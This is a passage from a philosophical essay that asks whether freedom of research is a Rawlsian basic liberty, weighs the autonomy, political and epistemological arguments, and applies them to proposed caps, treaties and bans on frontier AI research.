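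Rawls describes two ways of drawing up the list of basic liberties. One is to survey the constitutions of democratic states, list the liberties they normally protect, and examine the role of those liberties in the constitutions that have worked well. Freedom of research has a fair claim to be basic on this historical test, since some constitutions, including Germany's, name it, though others leave it to general freedoms such as speech. But a survey isn't enough to show that a liberty is basic, because many constitutions also protect rights to acquire and bequeath property, which Rawls refuses to count as basic.

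Rawls's other way of drawing up the list of basic liberties is to ask which liberties are essential social conditions for developing the two moral powers adequately and using them fully over a complete life. He leaves out wider property rights because he cannot see that citizens need them for this. Freedom of research can still qualify even though most people never run an experiment and are no worse as citizens for it. Most people never stand for office or found a religion either, and those liberties are on the list. A liberty can be essential because it is open to anyone who comes to need it. *What Are Basic Liberties?* proposes a test of probability that would make the argument even easier to make.

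Rawls's method allows additions to the list of basic liberties. He treats any list as a starting point, which a better one can replace if the representatives would prefer his two principles with the new list. Philosophers can repeat this comparison until they can no longer tell by reflection which list is better. They then leave the details to constitution-makers, legislators and judges.

The representatives would have a reason to hesitate, because Rawls warns that lengthening the list of basic liberties weakens the protection of those already on it. Suppose a research team wants to record demonstrators' faces to study how crowds form, and the demonstrators object that people will stay away if they know cameras will identify them. If research is an ordinary liberty, the case is simple, because only the demonstrators have a basic liberty at stake. Once "scientific research" is on the list,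 a judge has to balance two basic liberties, and she can no longer use the priority of liberty to decide which should give way. The same would happen whenever an AI developer wanted private letters as training data, or a doctor wanted to test a drug on patients without their consent.

A defender can avoid much of this trouble by making a narrower claim. The legal scholar Mary Cheh takes scientific freedom to cover thought, learning, research and the reporting of results. Freedom of thought and expression already covers all of these except research, so only research would need adding to the list of basic liberties, and it is also the most likely to conflict with other people's rights. John Coggon, who quotes Cheh in his chapter of Giordano, Coggon and Cappato's *Scientific Freedom* (2012), argues that inquiry should be a political priority but does not need a specific right. He thinks protecting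 it by other means takes proper account of competing concerns and gives the various things people call science a wider basis. Coggon is not a Rawlsian and would judge the value of science case by case, but his conclusion suits a Rawlsian who wants to keep the list short and who can protect inquiry under freedom of thought, as Nickel does.

### Wilholt's road-building objection

Wilholt does not think the autonomy argument does much to justify freedom of research in modern science. One of his objections, in Forschung & Lehre, is that people have to weigh autonomy against other ideals, such as happiness, justice and solidarity. A Rawlsian would answer that the priority of liberty exists to prevent exactly this weighing. Wilholt has more confidence in the objection that the argument gives a reason not to hinder an individual who seeks, by her own powers, knowledge that matters to her own freedom,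 whereas science today is a collective enterprise that runs on public money. Public roads add to everyone's freedom of movement, yet nobody demands a freedom of road building. Similarly, science sometimes produces knowledge that makes everyone freer, but this does not show that scientists must be free in how they look for it.

Kurt Bayertz (2006) similarly objects in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom* that the classic defences of free science rest on assumptions that do not always fit the way research now works, and that they take too little account of how profoundly science has changed. The Human Genome Project, for example, was far removed from Fichte's picture of a thinker who investigates in order to become an independent being. According to Philip Kitcher, governments spent large sums on the project, and its supporters often defended it in public by its medical benefits, while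 policy-makers talked more in private about the economic ones.

Wilholt's reply is convincing as an objection to state support. His main case in 2006 was space science, where researchers need governments to pay for the flights, and a wish to understand the universe does not oblige taxpayers to fund them. But the limits proposed for AI are mostly prohibitions. A scientist who loses a government grant can look for money elsewhere, but other funding does not help her if the experiment itself is a crime. If she objects to the prohibition, she is asking only that nobody obstruct her, which Wilholt concedes to individuals.

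The comparison with roads also applies to privately funded AI research, even though a company that buys its own chips uses no public money. A firm that wants to build a private toll road needs permission too, and hardly anyone thinks that planning law violates its basic liberties. Road building has no special protection because it is not a way of examining one's ends, whoever pays for it. Someone who defends AI research as a basic liberty therefore has to show that training a large model is a way of examining one's ends.

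The case that research freedom is a basic liberty is difficult to make for the biggest companies. Investors supply the money, managers choose the questions and the firm may keep the answers secret. Rawls attributes moral powers to citizens, so a company has none. Its employees do, but at work they largely pursue their employer's ends. In a statement on the freedom of science, Freie Universität Berlin requires above all that research actually aim to find the truth. A training run meant only to make a chatbot more popular would not meet that requirement, though the same company might do another to find out why models deceive people.

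Wilholt's reply goes too far if it means that a collective enterprise can never claim the freedom of its members. Churches are collective enterprises with budgets and paid staff, yet liberty of conscience protects the people who worship in them. Rawls says that people cannot really exercise liberty of conscience unless they have the freedom to associate with like-minded citizens. By the same reasoning, a group that pools its savings to rent computers and study how models reason has whatever claim each member has alone, though that claim weakens as the members lose control over which questions the group studies.

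The autonomy argument is strongest for individuals and small groups. The draft treaty's cap on training FLOP mostly leaves them alone, but its ban on certain research topics would affect them much more, because it applies even to work done with pencil and paper. Someone who relies on autonomy therefore has a better case against the topic ban than against the training cap. She would also have little basis for opposing a ban on fully automated AI research, because Wilholt's version of the argument covers only what people find out by their own powers.

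*Scientific freedom* (Wilholt, 2010) reconstructs two major arguments for that freedom, one about the efficient organisation of science and the other about the information that citizens need. Neither appeals to autonomy. Wilholt concluded that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate, never end one. But a basic liberty is supposed to end at least one kind of debate, about whether the public would be better off without it.

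### Does a calling include its instruments?

Wilholt remarks in Forschung & Lehre that the words "free research" make some people think first of Galileo and others of Josef Mengele, the doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. Both men could have said they were seeking knowledge. A vocation for research therefore cannot justify every method, and hardly anyone thinks it does. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Coggon discusses in the collection by Giordano and colleagues, points out that if knowledge outranked all other values, parents would willingly give up their children for tests of toxic chemicals, since such tests might be the only way to learn fully what the chemicals do to the human body.

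Under Rawls's theory, researchers also may not use people without their consent, because the integrity of the person is itself a basic liberty. Religious vocations have the same limit, so a priest whose god demands human sacrifice may not perform one. But these examples all involve using someone without consent. Training a model need not do that, so the examples do not show that the law may forbid such training.

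A scientist's vocation does not entitle her to own a data centre, just as a monk's does not entitle him to a cathedral. But a law that bans an instrument for everyone is a different matter. If a government in 1610 had banned the telescope, it would have made most of astronomy impossible, even if it had let people hold any astronomical opinion they liked.

Rawls holds that freedom of association is protected partly because people cannot exercise liberty of conscience without it. This suggests that freedom of inquiry would protect the use of an instrument if nobody could investigate the question without it, but not merely because it was the fastest or most convenient one. A biologist who could learn the same thing from cell cultures would have no basic liberty to use live animals.

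A scientist who wants to know how large models learn to deceive their users often does not need a new training run. She can train small models or examine existing large ones, which the draft treaty would leave in use. As long as these methods can answer her question, a cap on training only makes her research less convenient. Her claim to be free to train a new model would be much stronger if some kinds of deception appeared only in models more capable than any yet built, because she could not study them without building one. Those are also the models that the treaty is most meant to prevent.

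## The case that research is protected because citizens need independent knowledge

Suppose a government uses an AI model to choose whose tax returns to audit, and a researcher wants to test whether the model picks out people who donate to the opposition. Even if she finds the work dull and feels no calling to do it, the government should not be able to stop her, because voters need to know the answer and the government has an obvious motive to hide it.

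Citizens need knowledge that people in power have not steered, and on this argument the law should protect research as far as it supplies that knowledge. The justification is the interest of the public, most of whom are not researchers, rather than the researcher's autonomy. The protection can be very strong, but it does not cover all research.

### From Condorcet to the German liberals

In April 1792 the mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet presented a plan for public education to France's Legislative Assembly. In his report, which Hippeau reprinted in *L'instruction publique en France*, Condorcet argued that no public power should have the authority, or even the influence, to stop new truths from developing or to prevent the teaching of theories that conflict with its policies or its momentary interests.

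The French constitution recognised the nation's permanent right to reform its laws. Citizens cannot use that right properly if the government decides what they learn about those laws, so Condorcet thought an authority that chose which opinions to teach would usurp part of the nation's sovereignty. He did not want schools to present even the constitution as handed down from heaven.

Condorcet also designed institutions to protect this independence. A national society of scholars would choose its own members and supervise education, free from the executive. He admitted that public institutions could not be fully independent, so he made them answerable only to the elected assembly, which he considered the least corruptible power. Because scholars might become a power in the state, he divided the society into four classes, each of which could rule only on its own subjects. He also relied on private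 learned societies to criticise the national one.

He trusted elected assemblies too much. The next one, the National Convention, ordered his arrest after he criticised the Jacobins' constitution and their purge of opponents, according to the *Editors' Introduction* to a translation of his *Sketch* of human progress, and he died in a prison cell.

German liberals took up the idea in the 1840s. The historian Friedrich Dahlmann wrote that science could not possibly give up its power to be inconvenient to governments, as Wilholt recounts in Forschung & Lehre. In 1848, at Dahlmann's suggestion, a committee included the freedom of science in its draft list of basic rights. The Frankfurt parliament then adopted the principle that science and its teaching are free. Its constitution never came into force, but its list of rights influenced later ones.

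*Science and Democracy*, Hilligardt and Wilholt's chapter on how a democracy should organise science, quotes Julius Fröbel, who sat in that parliament. Fröbel wanted majorities to rule on ends, but he wanted "freedom and anarchy in the realm of theory". On this division, voters may decide how much danger from AI they will accept, but they cannot settle by a vote how dangerous it is. The Statement on Superintelligence divides the decision similarly, leaving scientists to judge whether the work would be safe and the public to decide whether it wants the work to go ahead. However, Fröbel's formula fits theories better than experiments, because someone who trains a model to learn about it also creates a new model, and a majority may have a say in that.

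### The political argument

Wilholt calls the modern version of this reasoning the political argument for scientific freedom. It has four steps:

1. Citizens should be able to form political preferences that reflect their own interests and values, which requires reliable beliefs about how laws and policies will affect them.
2. Modern policies work through complicated natural, technical and economic processes, so reliable beliefs about them often depend on scientific findings.
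3. Governments gain when those findings favour them, and so have a motive to influence the people who produce them.
4. A government that does so shapes the very preferences that are supposed to control it. Science therefore needs a separation of powers, like the one that keeps ministers from deciding court cases.

A government that steers science is like one that counts the votes in its own election. Even if the result is correct, citizens have less reason to accept it. Wilholt therefore thinks such influence undermines the government's legitimacy as well as the quality of its decisions.

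Hilligardt and Wilholt assume only that citizens know more with access to scientific findings than without it. This knowledge matters whether one thinks of democracy as a public debate or just as a way of adding up people's preferences. They reject the idea that science and democracy always support each other, partly because science has worked alarmingly well under dictatorships, and the argument does not depend on it.

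The separation-of-powers argument supports protecting science as a whole more than protecting any one scientist. If the government stops a researcher's project but other independent teams can answer the same question, the public can still get the knowledge, even though she may lose something important to her. The argument that free inquiry produces more useful knowledge gives greater weight to individual choice.

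Unlike the autonomy argument, the political argument also protects publicly funded science. Wilholt's comparison with road building does not apply here, because roads do not help voters judge the government that builds them. A state that funds research must do so without dictating the results.

It is harder to say who should choose the research questions. A minister can prevent an awkward finding by never funding the research, so the need for independent knowledge supports scientists' freedom to choose their topics. But scientists left to themselves may neglect what the public needs. Hilligardt and Wilholt think that science has a duty to respond to citizens' interests and to treat them fairly, and they repeat Kitcher's complaint that research favours mild conditions such as acne over malaria, which mostly affects poorer people. Kitcher would have groups of citizens from different parts of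 society help choose the questions, after first learning how the research works. Such a group could ask for more work on how AI affects wages without giving a minister control over the findings.

### From political speech to research

The political argument fits Rawls's first fundamental case, in which citizens apply their sense of justice to politics. Rawls includes facts as well as opinions in the central range of political speech, so the state may not forbid people to discuss "questions of general and particular fact" that bear on the justice of the basic structure.

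Rawls also thinks that the press cannot inform voters if criticising the government is a crime. A law that punished the tax researcher for publishing her results would come close to making such criticism a crime again, because her results are evidence-based criticism of the government.

Rawls is writing about discussing facts, but researchers also want to discover them. His account of significance connects the two, because a liberty can also be significant by protecting the informed use of the moral powers. A jury that could debate but never hear a witness would not reach an informed verdict, and the same is true of voters who may discuss the tax model but may not let anyone test it. This does not entitle investigators to use any means they like. For example, a reporter may not burgle the tax office, even if the public would learn a great deal from the files.

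On this reading, research freedom is partly a basic liberty. Wilholt's conclusion is weaker, because he thinks no justification of research freedom is absolute and each has to be weighed against competing interests. If the government said that news of a biased tax model would lead people to stop paying taxes and so damage the economy, a Rawlsian would refuse to weigh that damage against research freedom. Wilholt would have to weigh it, though he might well decide that the freedom matters more.

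### Which AI research it protects

Three kinds of AI research have a strong claim to this protection. Studies of a model's dangers help voters judge whether to license or ban such models. Studies of its social effects, for example on wages or elections, are relevant to economic and electoral law. Research into how a government uses AI, like the test of the tax model, lets citizens check the people who govern them.

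Work that only makes models more capable has a weaker claim to protection on these grounds. A voter can judge a law on AI chips without knowing how to design a faster chip. Most of the topics that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict, including better training methods and chip manufacturing, are of this kind. Critics of the treaty therefore get less support from the political argument than from the autonomy argument, which protects a person working alone at a whiteboard on any topic.

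Research into evading the treaty's caps, which the draft would also restrict, is different because it can reveal whether the treaty works. If a scientist discovers that inspectors cannot detect training runs spread over many small sites, she has learned that the treaty does not work as its supporters say. Citizens of every member state have an interest in knowing this, and the governments that signed the treaty have a motive to hide it. A law could reasonably stop her from publishing instructions for evading the caps, but not from announcing that the inspections fail.

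Almost any finding could matter to some law, so the political argument risks becoming a defence of all research. Battery chemistry affects energy policy, and a better video game might affect how children spend their time. Defenders of the argument have to treat protection as a matter of degree, as Rawls does with the significance of liberties, and ask how directly citizens need a finding to judge a policy. Many cases would still be disputed. If AI is about to transform the economy, how fast models are improving may be one of the most important political facts, although the people who measure it mostly want to build better models.

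### Suppressing findings and banning procedures

The argument that citizens need independent knowledge rules out laws that forbid a finding. For example, a law that made it a crime to publish evidence of bias in a tax model would take effect only when the evidence was unwelcome. The rule that doctors may not test drugs on patients without consent forbids a procedure instead. It applies whether or not the drug works, so nobody can use it to select results.

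The draft treaty's cap on training bans a procedure, regardless of whether the results would show large models to be safe or dangerous. It may therefore be compatible with the political argument for protecting research, provided that the danger is real and citizens can still get the knowledge they need.

A ban on studying a topic resembles a ban on findings about it. A law against studying how AI models deceive people would apply whatever a study found, but it would leave citizens with no findings about such deception. If the government had assured them that its own models were honest, nobody could check that claim.

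Some procedural bans would do the same. A law might forbid anyone to probe a released model for faults without its developer's consent, on the ground that probing helps criminals. The law would not mention findings, but probing for faults mostly produces unfavorable ones. Whether a limit is neutral therefore depends partly on what people can still find out under it. A ban may just make them spend more time and money answering a question another way, but if there is no other way, the legislature has suppressed the answer even if it did not intend to.

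Vague limits can also suppress findings. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The agency largely stopped funding research on guns, although Congress had not forbidden it. A rule against AI research that "undermines public confidence" could have a similar effect even if no one were prosecuted.

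Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. If a team shows that a model can design a new pathogen, the public needs to know that it can, but citizens don't need the design itself to decide how to vote. The political argument for protecting research therefore allows the design to be withheld, as long as someone independent of both the government and the developer has checked the claim. Without that check, the government or the developer could invent or hide a danger and say the evidence was too risky to publish.

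Condorcet's point about sovereignty raises a further problem for moratoria, because people who have the right to change a law need to be able to find out whether it is a mistake. If a ban on superintelligence also stopped the experiments that could produce the scientific agreement needed to lift it, the ban might last long after it was needed. The draft treaty's exceptions for safety evaluations only partly solve this problem, because the American and Chinese vetoes would let the two governments most responsible for the ban control much of the evidence against it.

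### When studying a capability means building it

In practice, it is hard to separate studying models from making them more capable. Suppose voters want to know whether a model much larger than any existing one could persuade people to change their votes. Researchers can test smaller models and extend the trend, but if the ability appears suddenly at a certain size, their prediction will be wrong. Somebody has to train the large model to find out for certain, and if it has the ability, the research will have created a dangerous model.

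Someone who defends research because citizens need knowledge can reply that citizens can get the finding without everyone being free to produce it. Someone who relies on autonomy can't give this reply. One team could train the model in a secure building and publish what it learned without releasing the weights. The public would then have its answer, even though a scientist outside the team could fairly say that the law had shut her out.

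A single team is easy to steer. Hilligardt and Wilholt think the political argument favours a variety of approaches, because researchers who disagree correct one another's mistakes and serve citizens with different values. Several teams would be harder to steer than one, but each would have a copy of the dangerous model that someone could steal, and the argument does not establish how many teams would be enough.

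Before voters support a cap on computation, they need to know how fast the cost of training AI to a given level of ability is falling. They do not need to know how to reduce that cost further, but the same paper might explain both. A government could let researchers publish the figure without the method, but then outsiders could not check the figure and would have to trust whoever had seen the method.

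### Do citizens use what science finds?

The political argument assumes that people base their political preferences on evidence, at least some of the time. Hilligardt and Wilholt discuss reasons to doubt this. In the United States, almost all liberal Democrats believe global warming is real, but fewer than half of conservative Republicans do. Group loyalty shapes people's opinions even when they are well informed and politically active. If voters accept only the findings that suit their party, independent science may do little to improve their choices.

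This objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Many voters rely on journalists, courts and opposition politicians to use evidence for them, and those people cannot use evidence from research that was never allowed. A government that controlled research could also exploit party loyalty more easily, because its opponents would have no findings of their own to cite. But the objection does count against the claim that publication is enough. Some philosophers conclude that scientists should campaign for their findings and borrow methods from marketing. That might get more people to listen, but it would also give people a reason to treat scientists like politicians.

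### Dependence on AI companies

Condorcet was mainly worried about governments and priests. Wilholt's version of the argument also requires science to be free from steering by what he and Hilligardt call "similarly powerful actors". A company that builds a frontier model can decide who tests it, on what terms, and whether its own scientists may publish what they find. The company has much the same motive as a government to prefer favorable findings, since voters may respond to unfavorable ones by regulating it.

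The political argument therefore counts against control of frontier AI research by a few companies as well as by the state. A company cannot appeal to the argument to defend secrecy about its models' dangers, because secrecy deprives citizens of the knowledge that the argument is meant to secure. Its scientists can appeal to the argument against their employer as well as the state, because a contract that forbids them to reveal a serious danger looks much like a law that does so.

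Rawls gives a further reason to limit this power. He wants the political liberties to have "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. Because the political process has limited space, richer groups can combine to crowd others out. He therefore criticised the US Supreme Court for striking down limits on campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). A company that controls most of the evidence about its products has an advantage like a rich donor's in debates about regulating them. If the comparison holds, a law requiring the company to open its models to outside researchers would protect a basic liberty, and the priority of liberty would not rule it out.

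Moving control from companies to the state would not be enough to give citizens independent knowledge. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would end the companies' monopoly on knowledge of their newest models, but a government that wants to use those models for policing or war would share the companies' interest in keeping the models' faults secret. The evaluators would serve citizens better if they could publish without a minister's permission and if university researchers could repeat their tests. The draft treaty has a similar weakness. It would require large clusters to sit in monitored facilities, so independent scientists using them would be watched by the governments whose policies they might want to challenge.

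## The case that research freedom is a means to useful knowledge

On this view, research freedom is an instrumental good, valuable for the knowledge it produces, so a government may weigh it against other goods. A chemist looking for a better battery is more likely to find one if she can decide how to look, even if she feels no calling to the work and voters will learn little about their government from her results. This argument covers much more research than the argument from citizens' need for independent knowledge, including most of what AI companies do, but protects it less firmly.

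### Why many approaches are better than one

Researchers cannot tell beforehand which of their ideas will prove fruitful. A society that backs a single approach may back the wrong one and not find out for years. Someone is more likely to find an approach that works if researchers try many, including some that most experts think hopeless. People who choose for themselves will try a wider range of approaches than people who follow instructions, so a society that wants knowledge has a reason to leave researchers free.

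Wilholt (2012) calls this the epistemological argument because it concerns how people come to know things. He quotes an early version from the German jurist Nicolas Gundling, who compared the search for truth to climbing a peak among a thousand crags and bushes of opinion. Gundling said that even the most careful climbers slip, and asked who would ever reach the top if the others trampled on everyone who slipped.

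In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that silencing an opinion may suppress the truth, or the part of it that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold their own view as a prejudice and may forget what it means. He also thought that people cannot correct their mistakes by experience alone, because they have to discuss how to interpret it. For example, two laboratories might see a model give the same false answer but disagree about whether it was deceiving anyone. They would have to argue about what counts as deception before another test could settle the question.

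Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist at Manchester, applied similar reasoning to the organisation of science in *The Foundations of Academic Freedom* (1947). He imagined a group that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Giving each helper a separate set of pieces would be useless. They would do best if they all worked on the same puzzle, watched what the others added and decided for themselves where to try next. If each had to wait for a decision from a central office, everyone except its head would in effect stop contributing. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by adjusting to one another's results.

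He admitted the comparison is imperfect. A jigsaw has a solution that its manufacturer knows, and a piece either fits or doesn't, whereas scientists may disagree for years about whether a discovery is sound. He still thought science was coherent enough for the comparison to hold, because scientists continued to respect most of those who had been respected in their own time over the previous 400 years.

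Scientists also need to see one another's results. Polanyi expected that if they could no longer communicate, discoveries would continue at about the normal rate for a few years and then dry up. The argument therefore supports freedom to publish as well as freedom to experiment, and it counts heavily against the draft treaty's ban on publishing and teaching prohibited AI methods. An AI company does some of the same damage when it voluntarily keeps its methods secret.

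Polanyi did not extend this freedom to all research. A central authority can direct surveying, for example, because surveyors know in advance what ground to cover. He also thought that people doing research for war, public services or industrial profit must accept direction from whoever is responsible for that purpose. On this view, most scientists at an AI company would have no claim to academic freedom against their managers. But this does not imply that the state may forbid their work, because managers direct research in order to get problems solved.

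### Methods, questions and the value of the answer

Wilholt finds several limits to the epistemological argument. Variety in science comes from the choices of individual researchers and groups, so the argument gives no reason to shield science as a whole from outside influence. It also supports the free choice of methods better than the free choice of questions. Researchers are more likely to solve a given problem if they are free to approach it in different ways. But industrial laboratories and state programmes have produced many innovations on topics that others chose, so moderate limits on topics may do little harm. Restricting researchers to very narrow questions is more harmful, because a new method often changes the question slightly.

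Proposals to limit AI research fall on both sides of this distinction. A government that steered laboratories away from general-purpose models and towards drug discovery would limit the questions they study, which may be compatible with the argument. A ban on fully automated AI research, which the SAFE AI Act might permit, would remove a method. The epistemological argument counts against such a ban more than the autonomy argument does, because a machine might try approaches nobody else had thought of.

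A cap on training compute also removes a method of studying any question that needs a very large model. But it might increase the variety of research. If most laboratories are enlarging the same kind of model, a cap could push some of them towards ideas they had neglected.

Wilholt's last limit matters most for a moratorium. If freedom is valuable because it yields knowledge, it can never be worth more than that knowledge. Wilholt counts practical use as only part of knowledge's value, because people also value understanding the world and enjoy discovering things. But some findings contribute much more than others in all these respects, so the argument for freedom is stronger in some cases than in others.

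### When the harm is greater

A government that accepts the instrumental view may ban research when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. To find the expected harm, one multiplies the size of a possible disaster by its probability. Since a ban may leave some of the danger in place, only the part that it removes counts in its favour:

(p − p′) × H > B

Here p is the probability of the disaster without the ban, p′ is the probability with it, H is the harm the disaster would do, and B is the expected value of everything we would lose because of the ban, including knowledge.

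Suppose, with invented numbers, that a series of training runs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and a ban would reduce this to 1 in 4,000. The ban would save (0.001 − 0.00025) × 1,000,000 = 750 lives on average. If the runs would probably lead to medicines that save 500 lives, the ban is justified, but if the medicines would save 5,000, it is not.

Rawls's treatment of advertising shows how the law might handle a freedom that is useful but not basic. He thought economic policy should encourage advertising that tells buyers about prices and products, because competitive markets need well-informed consumers. But he also thought the law could punish false claims without proof that they threatened anyone's basic liberties. A government could similarly fund research, praise it and protect it from needless interference, yet still require licenses for the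 dangerous parts or forbid them.

Research differs from advertising in that a scientist who publishes an honest mistake may help others find the truth, while a seller who misstates a price doesn't help buyers. So even if research is an ordinary liberty, the epistemological argument requires the law to tolerate far more error in science than in advertising.

Some defenders of science reply that nobody can do this calculation, because the consequences of research are too hard to predict. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher gives an extreme case in which this reply fails. Suppose a study would reveal that cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish in the right proportions causes an explosion far larger than Hiroshima. Even the keenest defenders of science might agree that the study should not be done. But they would say that the consequences of nearly all other research cannot be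 calculated, so decisions about it should rest on the value of knowledge.

Kitcher doubts that knowledge has so much value. In a passage quoted in the Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he says he looked for every possible way to show that truth is "better than much profit" and found none. He adds that people know remarkably little about how inquiry affects the quality of their lives. If so, B may be as uncertain as p. A close case would then depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof, and Rawls's presumption against laws that lack a sufficient reason places it on the government.

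### Kitcher on research that narrows other people's lives

A single total also does not show who gains and who loses. Kitcher takes up this problem through a dispute about the biologist E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*. In the mid-1970s a group of scholars accused Wilson of claiming that present sex roles, xenophobia and competitive inequality are rooted in human nature, and called these conclusions unwarranted and politically dangerous. Wilson disowned many of them and accused his critics of damaging the spirit of free inquiry. Kitcher asks why free inquiry should outweigh everything else.

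People who defend freedom of research usually appeal to Mill, but Kitcher reads Mill differently. *On Liberty* grew out of debates about religious toleration, and Kitcher takes its defence of free discussion to be about the opinions by which people choose their goals and make sense of their lives. On his reading, Mill cared more deeply that each person should be free to pursue "our own good in our own way". Mill's argument might therefore not protect research that makes this harder for some people. Kitcher's reading is disputable, since Mill expressly included scientific opinions among those he wanted to be free.

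Kitcher imagines a society in which one group fares worse than others, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally inferior. Few say so in public any more, but many still half believe it. Scientists now propose to study whether members of the group are naturally less suited to some desirable position. He sets five conditions:

- Evidence that seemed to support the old belief would revive it, while evidence against it would hardly weaken it further.
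- A revival would make the group's lives worse, for example because the government would cut programmes that help them, while evidence against the belief would bring them no notable benefit.
- People tend to think the belief better supported than it is.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
- The bias is strong enough for most people to treat such evidence as near proof.

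Under these conditions the group can lose from the research but has no real chance of gaining, so its expected benefit is negative even if the scientists are honest and their evidence is evenly balanced. Kitcher concludes that the scientists ought not to do it. He suspects that some work in human sociobiology and behavioural genetics meets all five conditions. He finds good historical evidence of the bias, from the nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to later work on heritability, but concedes that the social effects would need much more study.

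One objection is that exceptions would undermine the practice of free inquiry, which does more good than harm. Kitcher answers that scientists could keep the practice and make exceptions only in clear cases, just as people can maintain the practice of promising without keeping every promise. Another objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. He replies that nearly everyone around them rejected their conclusions, so people were biased against those conclusions. By contrast, someone who now claims that a minority is naturally less intelligent may offend most academics but agree with what much of the public already suspects.

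Kitcher also rejects the reply that scientists have a right to inquire. Respecting rights imposes burdens, he says, and if those burdens fall unfairly on people who are already disadvantaged, there can be no such right. In his view, the important question is how a society distributes the freedom to think about and plan one's life. A Rawlsian could accept limiting one freedom to protect another, but would ask which basic liberty the research takes away. Lower self-respect and fewer opportunities are serious losses, but the disadvantaged people could still vote, worship and speak.

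Kitcher argues that some research is wrong, but he opposes making it illegal because a ban would probably make the prejudice worse. A child who asked why nobody may study racial differences in intelligence might be told that everyone knows what the studies would show. Researchers could also present themselves as heirs of Galileo. Kitcher expects that withdrawing public funds would have much the same effect. He does not expect moral appeals to work either, since the scientists most attracted to the subject are the least likely to accept that it meets his conditions. He would rather have people study when open debate works well and what makes it fail.

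### Criticism instead of abstention

Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, reports an objection from the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin. Conscientious scientists who stop studying group differences may leave the field to people who believe in natural inferiority, and the findings will get worse. A duty to abstain could also make long-term research impossible to plan, because science is global and its connections are unpredictable. Kitcher answered that nobody would take up some of the abandoned projects, and that conscientious scientists could still expose the fallacies in the others.

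Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Eigi proposes a remedy that requires no one to abstain. Data support a hypothesis only when combined with background assumptions, such as the assumption that a person's biology directly determines what she can achieve. Scientists who share an assumption often do not notice it, so they need critics who start from different ones. For example, when most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between males. Women who entered the field studied a wider range of behaviour and proposed new hypotheses.

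Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism. Scientists need public places to criticise one another, shared standards for judging criticism, a willingness to change their views in response, and equal intellectual authority. Eigi argues that if the researchers in a programme ignore their critics, other scientists may refuse to treat the programme's claims as knowledge, even if no outside body forbids the research. Policy-makers would then lose their scientific grounds for acting on those claims.

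She concedes that a whole community may share an unquestioned assumption, and she treats objectivity as a matter of degree. A greater difficulty is that Kitcher attributes much of the bias to the public. Even if scientists stop supporting a bad study, people who wanted to believe it can go on believing it.

In later work, Kitcher gave scientists a prominent part in setting the limits of inquiry. Elizabeth Victor (2013) argues in *Scientific Research and Human Rights* that discouraging research through conventional standards is open to the same objection Kitcher makes to official bans. This seems right, since an agreement among scientists to avoid a subject can look as much like a cover-up as a legal ban does.

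Victor places science between thinking and doing. She examines whether Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, or international human rights standards could justify limiting research that has a "disparate impact." In American law, a practice can have a disparate impact if it burdens one group more than others without mentioning that group. This approach would at least give courts a known standard to apply. But Title VII governs how employers treat workers, which is very different from limiting a study because of what readers may conclude from it.

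### From group differences to AI

Some AI research could meet Kitcher's conditions as they stand. Suppose a team trains a model to predict from photographs who will commit crimes, using arrest records that reflect biased policing. The results would be hard to interpret, and many people would believe them too readily. Their belief would harm the groups that the police already stop most often. A ban might persuade people inclined to believe the results that officials were hiding the truth.

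Kitcher's reason for opposing bans is much weaker when the danger lies in what the research creates. Studies of group differences do harm through what people believe, and a ban can strengthen those beliefs by arousing suspicion. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whatever people believe, and suspicion of a ban would not make it more capable. Voters who thought the danger was invented might still repeal the law.

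Longino's remedy has a similar limit, since criticism can discredit a finding but cannot disable a working model. Criticism is more useful for judging a company's claim that its model is safe. If the company tests the model in private and publishes only the conclusion, critics cannot examine the evidence, and the company does not have to answer them. Under Longino's conditions, outsiders then have little reason to treat the claim as knowledge.

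Talisse and Aikin's objection is more serious for AI. If careful laboratories stop training dangerous models, careless ones may continue, and just one of them could cause a disaster. The objection counts against abstaining from the study of group differences, but in AI it can count in favour of a law, because a law also binds careless laboratories.

Kitcher asks whom research harms, and the same question applies to AI. A new model might make a country richer on average while its poorest workers lose their jobs. If research is an ordinary liberty, Rawls's second principle could justify a limit that protected those workers, even if the total gains exceeded the losses.

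### Castro's case against a superintelligence ban

People who value research for its results can also oppose limits on it. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

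Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called such a ban "a profound mistake". In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says AI's benefits are already tangible, while many of the gravest risks remain speculative. He also argues that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give up the benefits and a strategic advantage without removing the danger. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development. ITIF also summarises an article in which he recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of outlawing advances in knowledge.

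In terms of the inequality, Castro thinks B is large, nobody has good evidence for a high p, and p′ would be almost the same as p. The point about China could decide the matter. If the ban in the earlier example only moved the training runs abroad and reduced the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10,000, it would save 100 lives on average, fewer than the 500 the medicines would save.

His comparison of tangible benefits with speculative risks is less convincing. The tangible benefits come from existing models, while the bill is about future ones. The medical benefits of superintelligence are also speculative. The argument about China would be much weaker if China joined the kind of agreement the bill directs the government to seek.

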